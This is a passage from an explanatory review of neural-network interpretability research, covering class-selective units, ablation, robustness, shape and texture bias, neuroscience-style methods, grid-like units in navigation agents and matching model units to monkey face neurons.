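The last two convolutional layers were an exception. Their best directions were about equally selective at every penalty strength, so the selectivity may well have moved from single units to combinations of units. This would be hard to avoid, because the output stage calculates the score for "cat" as a weighted sum of its inputs, and that score has to be higher for cats than for other images. Any network that classifies well must therefore have a direction that favours cats just before the output, even if no single unit does. The experiment shows that networks can work with less selective units near the output, but not that they can work without selective directions there.

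### Noisy images and deliberate attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested regularised networks on images altered by natural corruptions and by adversarial perturbations. Natural corruptions are changes that might happen to any photograph, such as noise or altered brightness and contrast. Adversarial perturbations are small pixel changes that an attacker calculates from the network's own weights to cause a mistake.

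Lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions. In the 18-layer network, average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. A 50-layer network improved on 14 of the 15 types, and the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network improved on 14 of 19. The results were generally similar after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy on clean images.

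Lowering selectivity made networks more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Once the perturbations were large enough to outweigh differences in clean accuracy, the more selective networks generally did better. Some defences only appear to work because they make it harder for an attacker to calculate a good perturbation. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos used perturbations calculated from ordinary networks. The more selective networks still withstood the stronger perturbations better, so this problem doesn't fully explain their advantage.

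The link also held in the other direction. Training networks on images altered in various ways, with a method called AugMix, lowered their selectivity, while training them on adversarial images raised it.

Leavitt and Morcos explain the trade-off partly by the number of dimensions that a layer's activity spans, which they measured as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations. In the early layers, the activity of less selective networks spanned more dimensions, which fits the monkey recordings of mixed neurons. Spreading information over many dimensions may dilute a random disturbance, but it also gives an attacker more directions to exploit. In selective networks, a small change to the image affected some units much more than others, which would make an attack less reliable. This explanation fits the measurements, but the researchers did not test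 it by changing dimensionality separately from selectivity.

A network with more selective units may classify clean or noisy photographs less accurately but be harder to attack, so the results don't support calling selectivity harmful in general.

### Selective units at the start of training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including both researchers from the 2020 studies, investigated why networks develop selectivity if they can do without much of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, and measured selectivity after every epoch. The network's layers form four successive modules.

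Selectivity rose steeply in all four modules during the first epoch, with much of the rise in the first fifth. In the first three modules it then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off. In the last module it stayed high, at about 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in the others. Ranadive and colleagues therefore describe the selective units in the earlier modules of a trained network as vestiges of early training.

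They also deleted units at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first and third modules, deleting selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the pattern in the second module was less clear. But deleting units at random did even more damage at every epoch, so selective units were never more important than the average unit.

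In the last module, deleting the most selective units did more damage than deleting random units throughout training. This differs from the 2018 result for later layers, which came from deleting units one at a time, and is closer to what Amjad and colleagues found by deleting units in groups.

### Suppressing the early surge

Ranadive and colleagues then used the selectivity regulariser to find out whether the early surge matters. They applied a very strong penalty, α = −20, to the first three modules and varied when it began and ended:

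| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, for 60 epochs | much lower, with no recovery |
| From the start, for four epochs | lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | close to an ordinary network |

The timing of the penalty made a large difference. A network that first trained for one epoch without the penalty could tolerate one far stronger than those that had ruined accuracy in the 2020 experiments. Smaller residual networks, with 18 and 34 layers, also did worse when the penalty began at the start of training than when it began at epoch 5.

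Applying a mild penalty of α = −1 from the start of training made little difference, so the findings don't contradict the improvement on Tiny ImageNet, where the same value of α gave the best accuracy. Enlarging the early surge by rewarding selectivity in the first epoch, or in the first four, also lowered accuracy.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network is close to linear when training begins, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. Selective units in the early layers would then offer a shortcut to a rough classification. In support, they found that activity in the first module closely resembled activity in the later modules during the first few epochs, but not afterwards. This does not establish the explanation, since layers can be similar for other reasons, and the researchers say the mechanism remains unknown.

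The size of the penalty suggests a simpler explanation. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. If its mean selectivity is 0.35, a penalty of α = −20 adds 7 to the loss. At the start of training, the network can therefore reduce its loss as much by making units unselective as by learning to classify. One easy way to do this is to make units respond identically to every image, which also makes them useless. After an epoch of ordinary training, the network has useful features, and destroying them would raise the cross-entropy. An equally strong penalty on some other property might do similar damage in the first epoch, but the study did not test this.

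The regulariser may also have been imprecise on ImageNet. In the 2020 studies, Leavitt and Morcos calculated selectivity separately for each batch of training images, and they described datasets with many classes as an open problem. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images, so each batch included at most 256 of the 1,000 classes, usually with only one image of each. If they calculated selectivity the same way, a single image that happened to activate a unit strongly could make the unit look selective for a whole class.

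Networks penalised for class selectivity from epoch 1 onwards did nearly as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that a finished network needs little selectivity in its early and middle layers. This conclusion does not cover the last module, where the researchers did not penalise selectivity and selective units remained important. Nor does the experiment show that selectivity is useless throughout training. A network may need it to get started, though the recovery after four epochs shows that missing the usual surge in selectivity does no permanent damage. The surge may have come later, once the penalty was gone.

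### Similar experiments in language models

All these networks classified images. Related research on language models has examined monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, such as Python code. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed suppressing these neurons during training. The method adjusts the layers before such a neuron so that the neuron responds less strongly, and the layers after it so that the output remains good without the strong response.

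To find these neurons, the method uses a score that is cheap to calculate during training:

score = (activation − mean)² / variance

A neuron with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 scores 16 when its activation is 3. A high score means that a response is unusually strong, but the neuron may still respond to more than one thing. A neuron that responds rarely, but to five unrelated topics, would also get high scores.

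Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argued for encouraging monosemanticity rather than suppressing it. They compared GPT-2 and Pythia models using a weight-based measure and found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size, although part of the case for suppression was that larger models seemed to have fewer monosemantic neurons. They then added a term to preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The term makes the model's activations for different inputs less alike, which they took as a sign of greater monosemanticity.

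On a test involving toxic text, the share of answers that another language model judged acceptable rose from 44% to 56% for a Llama 2 model and from 30% to 43% for its chat version. For a Llama 3 model, it rose only from 56% to 57%. But activations can differ between inputs without any neuron being monosemantic. For example, two neurons might have activations of (1, 1) for one text and (1, −1) for another. These patterns are uncorrelated, but the first neuron responds identically to both texts.

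Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, returned to suppression while training Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, and report that it was effective. They also tested the score on neurons that a separate method had identified as monosemantic, and found that it was higher when the input contained the neuron's feature. Scores fell as model size increased from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which conflicts with the mixed pattern that Yan and colleagues found using a different measure.

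The two approaches lead to opposite recommendations, but they manipulate different properties. One suppresses unusually strong responses, and the other makes patterns of activity less alike. Neither directly controls how many features a neuron responds to, so success with one is not strong evidence against the other.

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a way to change the importance of units separately from their selectivity. The method arranges units on a 16-by-24 grid and adds a training term that groups related units. A measure of the causal effect of the clusters associated with each class rose from 1.68 to 2.79, but individual neurons did not become more monosemantic. The evidence is thin, with only three training runs per setting. The difference is highly significant if each of the 20 classes in each run counts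 as a separate measurement, but not if each run counts once (p = 0.082). If the result holds up, training can make a network depend more on particular groups of units without making those units easier to label.

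## Methods taken over from psychology and neuroscience

In the experiments so far, researchers scored, deleted or retrained units inside networks. Psychologists can't do this to people, so they infer how people think from their answers to carefully chosen questions. Barrett and Botvinick tried this approach on image networks with two DeepMind colleagues a year before the study of selective units. Their paper, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), took its experiment from research on how children learn words.

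### The word-learning problem

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the problem in 1960 with a story about a linguist visiting people whose language is entirely unlike her own. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and one example isn't enough to tell which. Quine used the story to argue that we can't define meaning by what happens in the mind. Developmental psychologists instead asked what biases allow children to rule out most of the possible meanings.

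Psychologists have proposed several assumptions that may guide children as they learn words. Children may assume, for example, that a new word names a whole object and not one of its parts. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested for a shape bias. In such experiments, the researcher shows a child an object, gives it an unfamiliar name and asks whether the name applies to other objects. People tend to extend the name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. According to Ritter and colleagues, the bias is stronger in older children than in younger ones, and strongest in adults.

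Image classifiers pose a similar problem, because many properties of a photograph may predict its label and test accuracy doesn't show which ones the network uses.

### Shape against colour

The DeepMind researchers began with Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and used the activations just before its output stage as a description of each image. Their system learned a new word from one example by storing the description of the labelled image. It then gave any new image the label of the stored image with the closest description.

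They tested the system on triples of images. In one triple, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the colour match is a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings), and the shape match is a black tuning fork. The system stores the capo and the black fork under different labels, and then has to label the silver fork. The bias score is the share of triples in which the probe gets the label of the shape match:

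bias score = shape-match answers / all triples

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means always matching by shape. Linda Smith, one of the psychologists behind the 1988 study, supplied photographs of objects from her laboratory's shape-bias experiments. The photographs formed ten sets of three objects, each shown on five backgrounds, for 50 triples in all. One of the DeepMind researchers collected another 30 triples from the web in about two days.

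Inception scored 0.68 on the laboratory triples (34 out of 50) and 0.97 on the web triples (29 out of 30). The web test may have been easier. A black tuning fork and a silver one have the same shape, but they are also the same kind of object, so anything that helps a network recognise tuning forks counts as a preference for shape.

The researchers also tested Matching Networks, a design trained to learn from single examples. At each training step, the network receives a few labelled images and has to label a new one. The labels then switch to different classes, so the network can't memorise which label goes with which class. Matching Networks scored 0.70 on the laboratory triples and 1.00 on the web triples. Each took its input from an Inception network, and across 45 Matching Networks the bias closely followed that of the Inception network used. The bias also stayed constant while the Matching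 Network trained. A system built on an existing network may therefore inherit an unmeasured bias from it.

### Equal accuracy, different bias

Fifteen Inception networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Their shape bias varied widely, however, and had no significant correlation with accuracy. Networks that perform similarly on a standard test can therefore treat ambiguous images differently. Shape bias also fluctuated within a single network during training.

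The size of these differences is harder to judge. On the laboratory triples, the average score was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05, equal to only two or three of the 50 triples. The triples show just ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds, so changing the answer for one set on every background would shift a network's score by 0.10. A test with many more objects would give a better estimate.

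As a practical use of the result, Ritter and colleagues suggested that someone building a system to sort fruit, where colour is often more informative than shape, could train several networks and keep the one with the least shape bias.

They also proposed Matching Networks as a model of how people learn words, partly because the bias grows during training as it does during childhood. The parallel is loose, since children don't learn from a million labelled photographs. The researchers acknowledged that behavioural tests often can't reveal the mechanism behind a behaviour, and suggested deleting units to look for it.

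### Shape against texture

A network that favours shape over colour may still favour another feature over shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared shape with texture. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories.

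When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a 50-layer residual network and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception. This is consistent with the DeepMind result, because a network can rely more on texture than on shape and more on shape than on colour. The networks also recognised ordinary objects about as well in greyscale as in colour.

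The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A residual network of the same design trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. Networks can do well on ordinary ImageNet without learning overall shape. A network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct class in its top five for 70% of ordinary images, compared with 10% of the repainted ones.

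Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the elephant skin in such an image also adds colours and short contours, and that it covers the background as well as the cat. Participants in the experiment answered by clicking on category icons, which may have drawn their attention to outlines.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A 50-layer residual network with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into 9 tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. With 36 tiles, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. By this test, the network depended mainly on local shape, not texture.

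Modern training methods raised the residual network's figure from 28% to 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65%. Some other designs still depended heavily on local shape. Models trained on both images and text were closest to people. So current vision models don't share a single bias, and training matters at least as much as design.

Shuffling tiles has a drawback similar to setting a unit to zero. It removes information but also adds edges that ordinary photographs don't contain, so a network may fail because of those edges rather than the missing shape. The two studies also measure different things, since one uses images with conflicting cues to test which cue the network follows, and the other removes a cue to test how well the network performs without it.

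### Psychology experiments for agents

DeepMind extended the approach from classifiers to agents, which choose actions and learn from rewards. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) is a simulated psychology laboratory inside a 3D game world. The agent stands in front of a large screen and answers by looking at one of the objects on it. People can do the same tasks with a mouse, so researchers can compare them directly with agents.

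The researchers tested UNREAL, one of DeepMind's leading agents at the time. It was worse at making out small shapes than a person who saw the same 84-by-84-pixel image. It also learned more quickly to look at a large target than at a small one. When a large object worth one point appeared beside a small object worth two, UNREAL tended to choose the large one.

Leibo and colleagues thought this was because training adds up the corrections to each filter from every position in the image, so a larger object produces larger changes to the weights. They then altered the input to show the centre of the view in more detail, as the human eye does. The agent's scores improved on all eight levels of a laser-tag game in which players usually look straight at their targets. The explanation remains unproven because the change made the targets look sharper as well as larger.

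On other tasks, UNREAL failed in ways that game scores might not have shown. It could not learn to tell which way a cloud of dots was moving, notice a change between two displays or keep track of several moving objects. The human data are limited, however, because they come from a single expert observer who was also one of the researchers.

### A programme for studying trained networks

In their 2018 review, Barrett and colleagues proposed studying the inside of neural networks, which behavioural tests do not examine, using four methods that neuroscientists use or would like to use on brains. The first two are receptive field analysis, which shows what activates a unit, and ablation, which shows whether the network depends on it. Neither explains what the unit contributes, and comparing the receptive fields of two systems relies largely on judgement.

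Dimensionality reduction is a way to find simple patterns in the activity of many units. Suppose each of 100 units responds to its own mixture of an object's brightness and roundness. Every image then gives 100 activations, but two numbers are enough to reproduce them, which we could not discover by studying any single unit. Barrett and colleagues cite several signs that networks are highly redundant. In one study, researchers could predict most of a network's parameters from about 5% of them.

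A pattern of this kind may still be a by-product. If brightness varies greatly between photographs but is unrelated to their class, it will dominate the analysis even though it doesn't help the classifier. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment that addressed this problem in animals that controlled a device through their recorded brain activity. The researchers changed the rule that translated this activity into the device's output. The animals could adapt when the new rule required patterns within the usual low-dimensional set, but not when it required patterns outside it. The usual patterns therefore limited what the animals could learn.

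The remaining method compares whole populations of units, either between two networks or between a network and a brain. One way to do this is canonical correlation analysis. Another is to measure how similarly each system responds to every pair of images, then compare the two sets of measurements. A third is to predict recorded brain activity from a network's activations. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the middle layers of an image network best predicted activity in V4, an intermediate visual area, while the top layers best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area.

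Such a match doesn't show that the two systems recognise objects in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point to research suggesting that networks predict activity in the human visual system largely because they resemble people in how they represent texture, not contours.

In their review, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still don't fully understand the solutions that networks learn, even though they can record every unit and know every connection and training image. They concluded that better experimental tools won't be enough to explain the brain either, and that neuroscience also needs better data analysis and quantitative theories.

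### The microprocessor test

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods themselves might be at fault by using them on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. This chip powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The researchers simulated all 3,510 of its switching transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

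In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor and disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the others made no difference.

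The chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that it does. Its transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong were the only game tested that added two large numbers before drawing its first frame. Deleting a transistor that carries a digit in such sums would then stop only Donkey Kong from starting, even though hundreds of programs outside the test would need that transistor too. The deletions showed which transistors each game needed to start, but not what any transistor did.

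Other methods did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Dimensionality reduction found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording already had all the data there was, so they concluded that more data would not solve the problem.

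### What defenders of the methods can answer

Unlike a brain or a trained network, the chip was designed by engineers with little redundancy, and one stuck transistor can stop it altogether. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller, has only one type of transistor and contains no randomness.

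The deletion experiment was also crude. A transistor forced to stay on sends a false signal, so some of the failures may have come from that signal rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal function. Jonas and Kording measured only whether a game started, whereas researchers studying an image classifier can measure small losses of accuracy on each of hundreds of classes. Jonas and Kording say that deletions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

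Measuring damage class by class is a step in that direction, but it doesn't remove the danger. A unit whose deletion lowers accuracy only on bedrooms could still be like a Donkey Kong transistor. The evidence for the bed unit described earlier is stronger because its responses and the effects of deleting it both point to the same object.

The objection is also much weaker against some questions than against others. Morcos and colleagues asked whether a unit's selectivity predicts the damage from deleting it, and deleting units tests this directly. They did not claim to explain how a network classifies images. The microprocessor study even supports their main warning, because its transistors could be strongly tuned to something that had little to do with their function.

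Researchers have sometimes worked out how a trained network solves its task. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that judges which objects in a scene are nearer by comparing the views from two eyes. The network has to match points between the two views. By tracing its connection weights, Gonçalves and Welchman found that it relied mainly on negative weights to suppress false matches, where one might have expected positive weights that detect true ones. But this network had a single, well-defined task, a condition that Jonas and Kording said their own experiment lacked, and a neuroscientist could not easily trace the weights in a brain.

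Jonas and Kording wanted to keep the methods, but recommended testing them on systems whose workings we already know and using the failures to improve them. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had similarly argued that asking what it would mean to understand an artificial network about which we know everything could improve neuroscientists' experiments on brains, even if the answers don't carry over directly. However, a trained network is a less exacting test than a chip, because nobody has the right answer to check the results against.

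### What it would mean to understand a network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that a correct description of a neural network may be too long for anyone to grasp. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. A player who learned any small set of rules for Go would still improve considerably by learning the rest.

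Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because much of what we know about objects is a collection of separate facts. For example, no one could deduce from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. They say researchers can't readily compress ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't make sense of even the compressed versions. They list deleting units among several methods that fall far short of providing a good understanding of such networks.

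The code that defines and trains a network, by contrast, can be under 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the design, the goal of training and the learning rule, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The research on shape and texture gives them some support. Repainting the training images raised a network's preference for shape from 22% to 81%, which gives a short and useful explanation of the preference without referring to individual units.

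But their standard is demanding. They say that a good description of a trained network would let us write the network directly as a program, without training it. A description can fall far short of that and still be valuable. A bias score is a single number, but it helps predict how a network will label a new object. Knowing a network's design and training doesn't explain everything about it either. The 15 Inception networks had the same design, training images and learning rule, so the researchers had to test the trained networks to find out which had the strongest shape bias.

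## Selective units in DeepMind's own agents and models

While Morcos and colleagues were warning against explanations built on selective units, other DeepMind teams with some of the same members were presenting such units as discoveries. Rabinowitz worked on a navigating agent with units that resembled the brain's grid cells. He and Morcos worked on agents that play capture the flag. Botvinick was a senior author of a study that matched units in a model of faces to single neurons in monkeys.

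### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal moves around, and these places form a hexagonal grid across the floor. A place cell usually fires at only one place, and a head direction cell fires when the animal faces in a particular direction.

Neuroscientists have proposed that grid cells help animals track their position by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration. Grid cells might also let an animal work out a direct route to a remembered place. Suppose an animal runs along a straight track, where one group of grid cells repeats its pattern every 3 metres and another every 5 metres. At the 7-metre mark, the animal is 1 metre into the first pattern and 2 metres into the second. Its goal at the 11-metre mark is 2 metres into the first pattern and 1 metre into the second.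 Among distances of up to 7 metres in either direction, only 4 metres forward fits both changes. The animal can therefore find the distance by comparing two patterns of activity, even though neither is enough on its own.

DeepMind (2018) described its agent as a test of the theory that grid cells support this kind of navigation. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) began with a network that learned only path integration. At each moment, the network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to output the activity of simulated place cells and head direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its estimate of the rat's position was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained network.

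### Scoring a unit as grid-like

The researchers examined a layer of 512 units just before the output. For each unit, they mapped its average activation across the arena and calculated how well the map matched copies of itself shifted by various distances. If the unit has a hexagonal pattern, the results form six peaks around a centre. The researchers then took a ring around the centre, rotated it in steps of 30 degrees and correlated each rotated ring with the original:

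gridness = lowest correlation at 60° and 120° − highest correlation at 30°, 90° and 150°

A hexagonal pattern matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by the other angles. If the correlation is 0.8 at 60 degrees and 0.7 at 120 degrees, and the highest correlation at the other angles is 0.2, gridness is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A square pattern matches itself at 90 degrees, so its score is negative. The researchers repeated the calculation with rings of different sizes and kept the highest score.

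Banino and colleagues counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score was above 0.37. Only about 5% of maps passed this threshold after randomly repositioning each map's patches of activity. In the trained network, 129 of the 512 units (25%) passed. When they retrained the network 100 times, the average was 23%.

Without dropout, however, no grid-like units appeared. This may be partly because the output stage takes weighted sums of the 512 activations, and those weights can undo any remixing of the units. Without dropout, a layer in which every unit blended several grid patterns could do the task as well as a layer with one pattern per unit. Dropout silences individual units, so performance then depends on how the network divides information among them. But Zhou and colleagues found fewer describable units in an AlexNet trained with extra dropout, so dropout doesn't favour such units in general.

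### Silencing the grid-like units

Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that searched a virtual arena for a hidden goal. The agent scored 10 points each time it reached the goal, then restarted from a random place. A second network chose the agent's movements. It received the grid layer's current activity and a "goal code", a copy of the layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal.

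Banino and colleagues report an average score of 289, versus 238 for an agent that received the activity of simulated place cells instead. When they swapped the goal code for one recorded somewhere else in the arena, the agent went straight to that place and circled it. This is strong evidence that the agent used the code to navigate. But the swap replaced the activity of the whole layer, which also contained units resembling head direction cells and cells that respond near walls.

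To test the grid-like units in particular, the researchers silenced a quarter of the goal code, or 64 of the agent's 256 units. They expected an ordinary agent to fail completely with an incomplete code, so they first trained agents with a random 20% of it silenced and took the one that performed best. They then ran 100 episodes for each kind of deletion:

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
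|---|---|
| The quarter with the highest gridness | 126.1 |
| A random quarter | 152.5 |
| A quarter with patchy maps but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the agent's score by 17%, or two to three goal visits per episode, compared with silencing random units. Silencing the grid-like units also made the distance to the goal harder to decode from the network that controlled the agent's movements. Banino and colleagues call the effect on performance relatively mild and suggest that training with an incomplete code had made the agent robust.

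The effect was fairly mild. In the ordinary agent, 55 of 256 units (about 21%) were grid-like. If the agent in this experiment had a similar share, the deletion removed nearly all the grid-like units from the goal code, yet the agent still scored 83% as much as it did after a random deletion. The supplement doesn't report this agent's score with the goal code intact, so we can't tell how much the random deletion itself lowered the score.

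The comparison may also overstate the importance of the grid-like units. In both control conditions, the researchers avoided silencing units with strong head direction tuning, but they don't mention doing the same when they silenced the most grid-like units. In the original path integration network, 11% of the grid-like units were also tuned to direction. Some of the extra damage may therefore have come from losing information about direction.

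The size of the effect is less certain than the paper suggests. The difference between deleting grid-like units and deleting random ones is 0.38 standard deviations, with a reported confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42. With 100 episodes per condition, the standard formula gives a much wider interval of about 0.10 to 0.66. This still excludes zero, but all the episodes came from one agent, and another agent might have divided its information differently.

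### Do grid-like units come from the task or from the design?

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete criticised this line of research in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many designs and argued that grid-like units depended more on particular choices, such as the form of the simulated place cells, than on path integration. If so, finding these units in a network is weak evidence about why brains have grid cells.

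Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that the choices were not arbitrary. They had developed a mathematical theory of how place cell signals shape the patterns a network learns, and argued that it correctly predicts which designs produce hexagonal grids.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a theory can correctly predict which designs produce grids even if path integration alone is not enough to produce them. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid cell theory, describes results that show how much the design matters. Early path integration networks by Cueva and Wei often developed square grids instead of hexagonal ones. A later network developed hexagonal grid cells when its simulated place cells had a "difference of Gaussians" shape, which is high at the centre and lower in a surrounding ring. But all its grid cells belonged to a single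 module, a group with a shared scale and orientation, whereas rodents have several modules.

The review also reports a more specific concern from Sorscher and colleagues, that the supposed grid cells in a large reinforcement learning model with heavy dropout may be no more grid-like than filtered noise. The DeepMind agent fits that description. Blurring a random image leaves patches of similar size, and by chance some of them will lie in a roughly hexagonal arrangement. The threshold of 0.37 may not rule this out, because it was set by moving patches to random positions, which could destroy the fairly even spacing that blurred noise already has. Sorscher and colleagues defend the idea that path integration can produce grid cells, but they doubt that these units are good examples.

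This dispute is about why the units arise and how closely they resemble cells in the brain. It doesn't overturn the deletion result, since units with high gridness could be useful to the agent even if rats have no similar cells.

### Units that track the state of a game

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the other team's flag and carry it back to its own base. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and learned by playing about 450,000 games with and against one another. They won more often than strong human players. *Science* published the work in 2019.

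To find out what information about the game an agent's internal activity contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag. They applied these to different times in the past, present and future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the agent's internal activity, using the game's records as the correct answers. The classifier for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, where guessing would score 50%. For a simpler agent, the score was 70%.

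Jaderberg and colleagues also compared the activations of individual units across game situations and measured how well a single unit's activation predicted the situation. One unit was active only when a teammate was holding the opponents' flag. Another showed whether an opponent had taken the agent's own flag. The researchers compared these units to the concept cells found in people with epilepsy.

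After 45,000 games, information about the teammate's flag was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit had gradually come to represent it. Ranadive and colleagues later found that, by contrast, selectivity in the early and middle parts of image classifiers rose steeply at the start of training and then fell. The flag unit shows that a network doesn't always become less selective as it learns, although one unit is little evidence about the rest of the agent.

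Jaderberg and colleagues do not describe deleting single units in this analysis. Their "ablated" agents were trained without a whole component, such as the part that works on a slower timescale. They measured which pixels individual units were sensitive to, but this shows what drives a unit, not what it contributes to the agent's choices.

The paper concludes that the agents' compressed representation of the game enabled their complex behaviour. The evidence shows that the information was present, sometimes in a single unit, but not that the agent relied on that unit.

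We also don't know how abstract these units were. The screen shows players the status of the flags, so a unit that tracks a stolen flag may only detect a symbol in the display. Such a unit would still be useful, but closer to an edge detector than to a concept cell. Changing the display while leaving the game the same would help show whether a unit responds to the symbol or to the theft itself.

### Matching units to face neurons

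In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared an artificial model with neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In a 2020 preprint, they presented the work as a challenge to the view that the responses of single neurons there are too complex to interpret.

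Their model, a β-VAE, learned from photographs of faces without labels. One half of the model, the encoder, compresses each photograph into the activity of at most 50 units, and the other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the photograph from it. Training maximises:

accuracy of the rebuilt image − β × cost of the code

The penalty rises as the units' activity for a photograph departs from a standard pattern of independent random noise, so using a unit helps only if it improves the rebuilt image enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. Two units that both partly track hair length will usually add a larger penalty than a single unit that tracks it, so a higher β encourages the model to "disentangle" the faces, or give each feature its own unit. When the researchers varied one unit at a time, the faces the model generated changed in features such as hairstyle, age or smile.

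The researchers compared these units with earlier recordings of 159 neurons from a face-selective area in two monkeys. They predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the model's units, then measured how far the weights were concentrated on one unit:

concentration = 1 + Σ p × log_D(p)

Here D is the number of units in the model and p is each unit's share of the total weight. A neuron that depends on only one unit scores 1, and a neuron that depends equally on all the units scores 0. In a model with 16 units, a neuron that depends equally on two of them scores 0.75. The full "alignment score" gives more influence to neurons with larger total weights.

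Unlike canonical correlation analysis, this measure detects when a model's units mix features. A neuron that responds only to hair length would align well with a model that has separate units for hair length and age, but not with a model whose units each combine the two.

Higgins and colleagues found that the β-VAE's alignment with the neurons was about as high as a ceiling calculated from the neurons themselves. Models that disentangled the faces better also aligned better. When the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of them, alignment fell, which suggests that individual neurons, not just the population, matched the model's units. One neuron was sensitive to hair thickness and another to a smile.

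A neuron can depend on only one unit while most of its activity remains unexplained, so a high score doesn't mean that the unit predicts the neuron well. The researchers therefore did a more practical test with 62 faces that the model had not seen in training. They estimated the activity of twelve of the model's units from twelve matching neurons and had the model draw the faces from these estimates. The drawings looked more recognisable than those from the closest rival models, which needed twice as many neurons.

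This test shows that a few neurons carry enough information for a trained model to draw a recognisable face. It doesn't show that the monkey needs those neurons or reads them one at a time. Higgins and colleagues didn't delete any neurons in the brain or units in the model.

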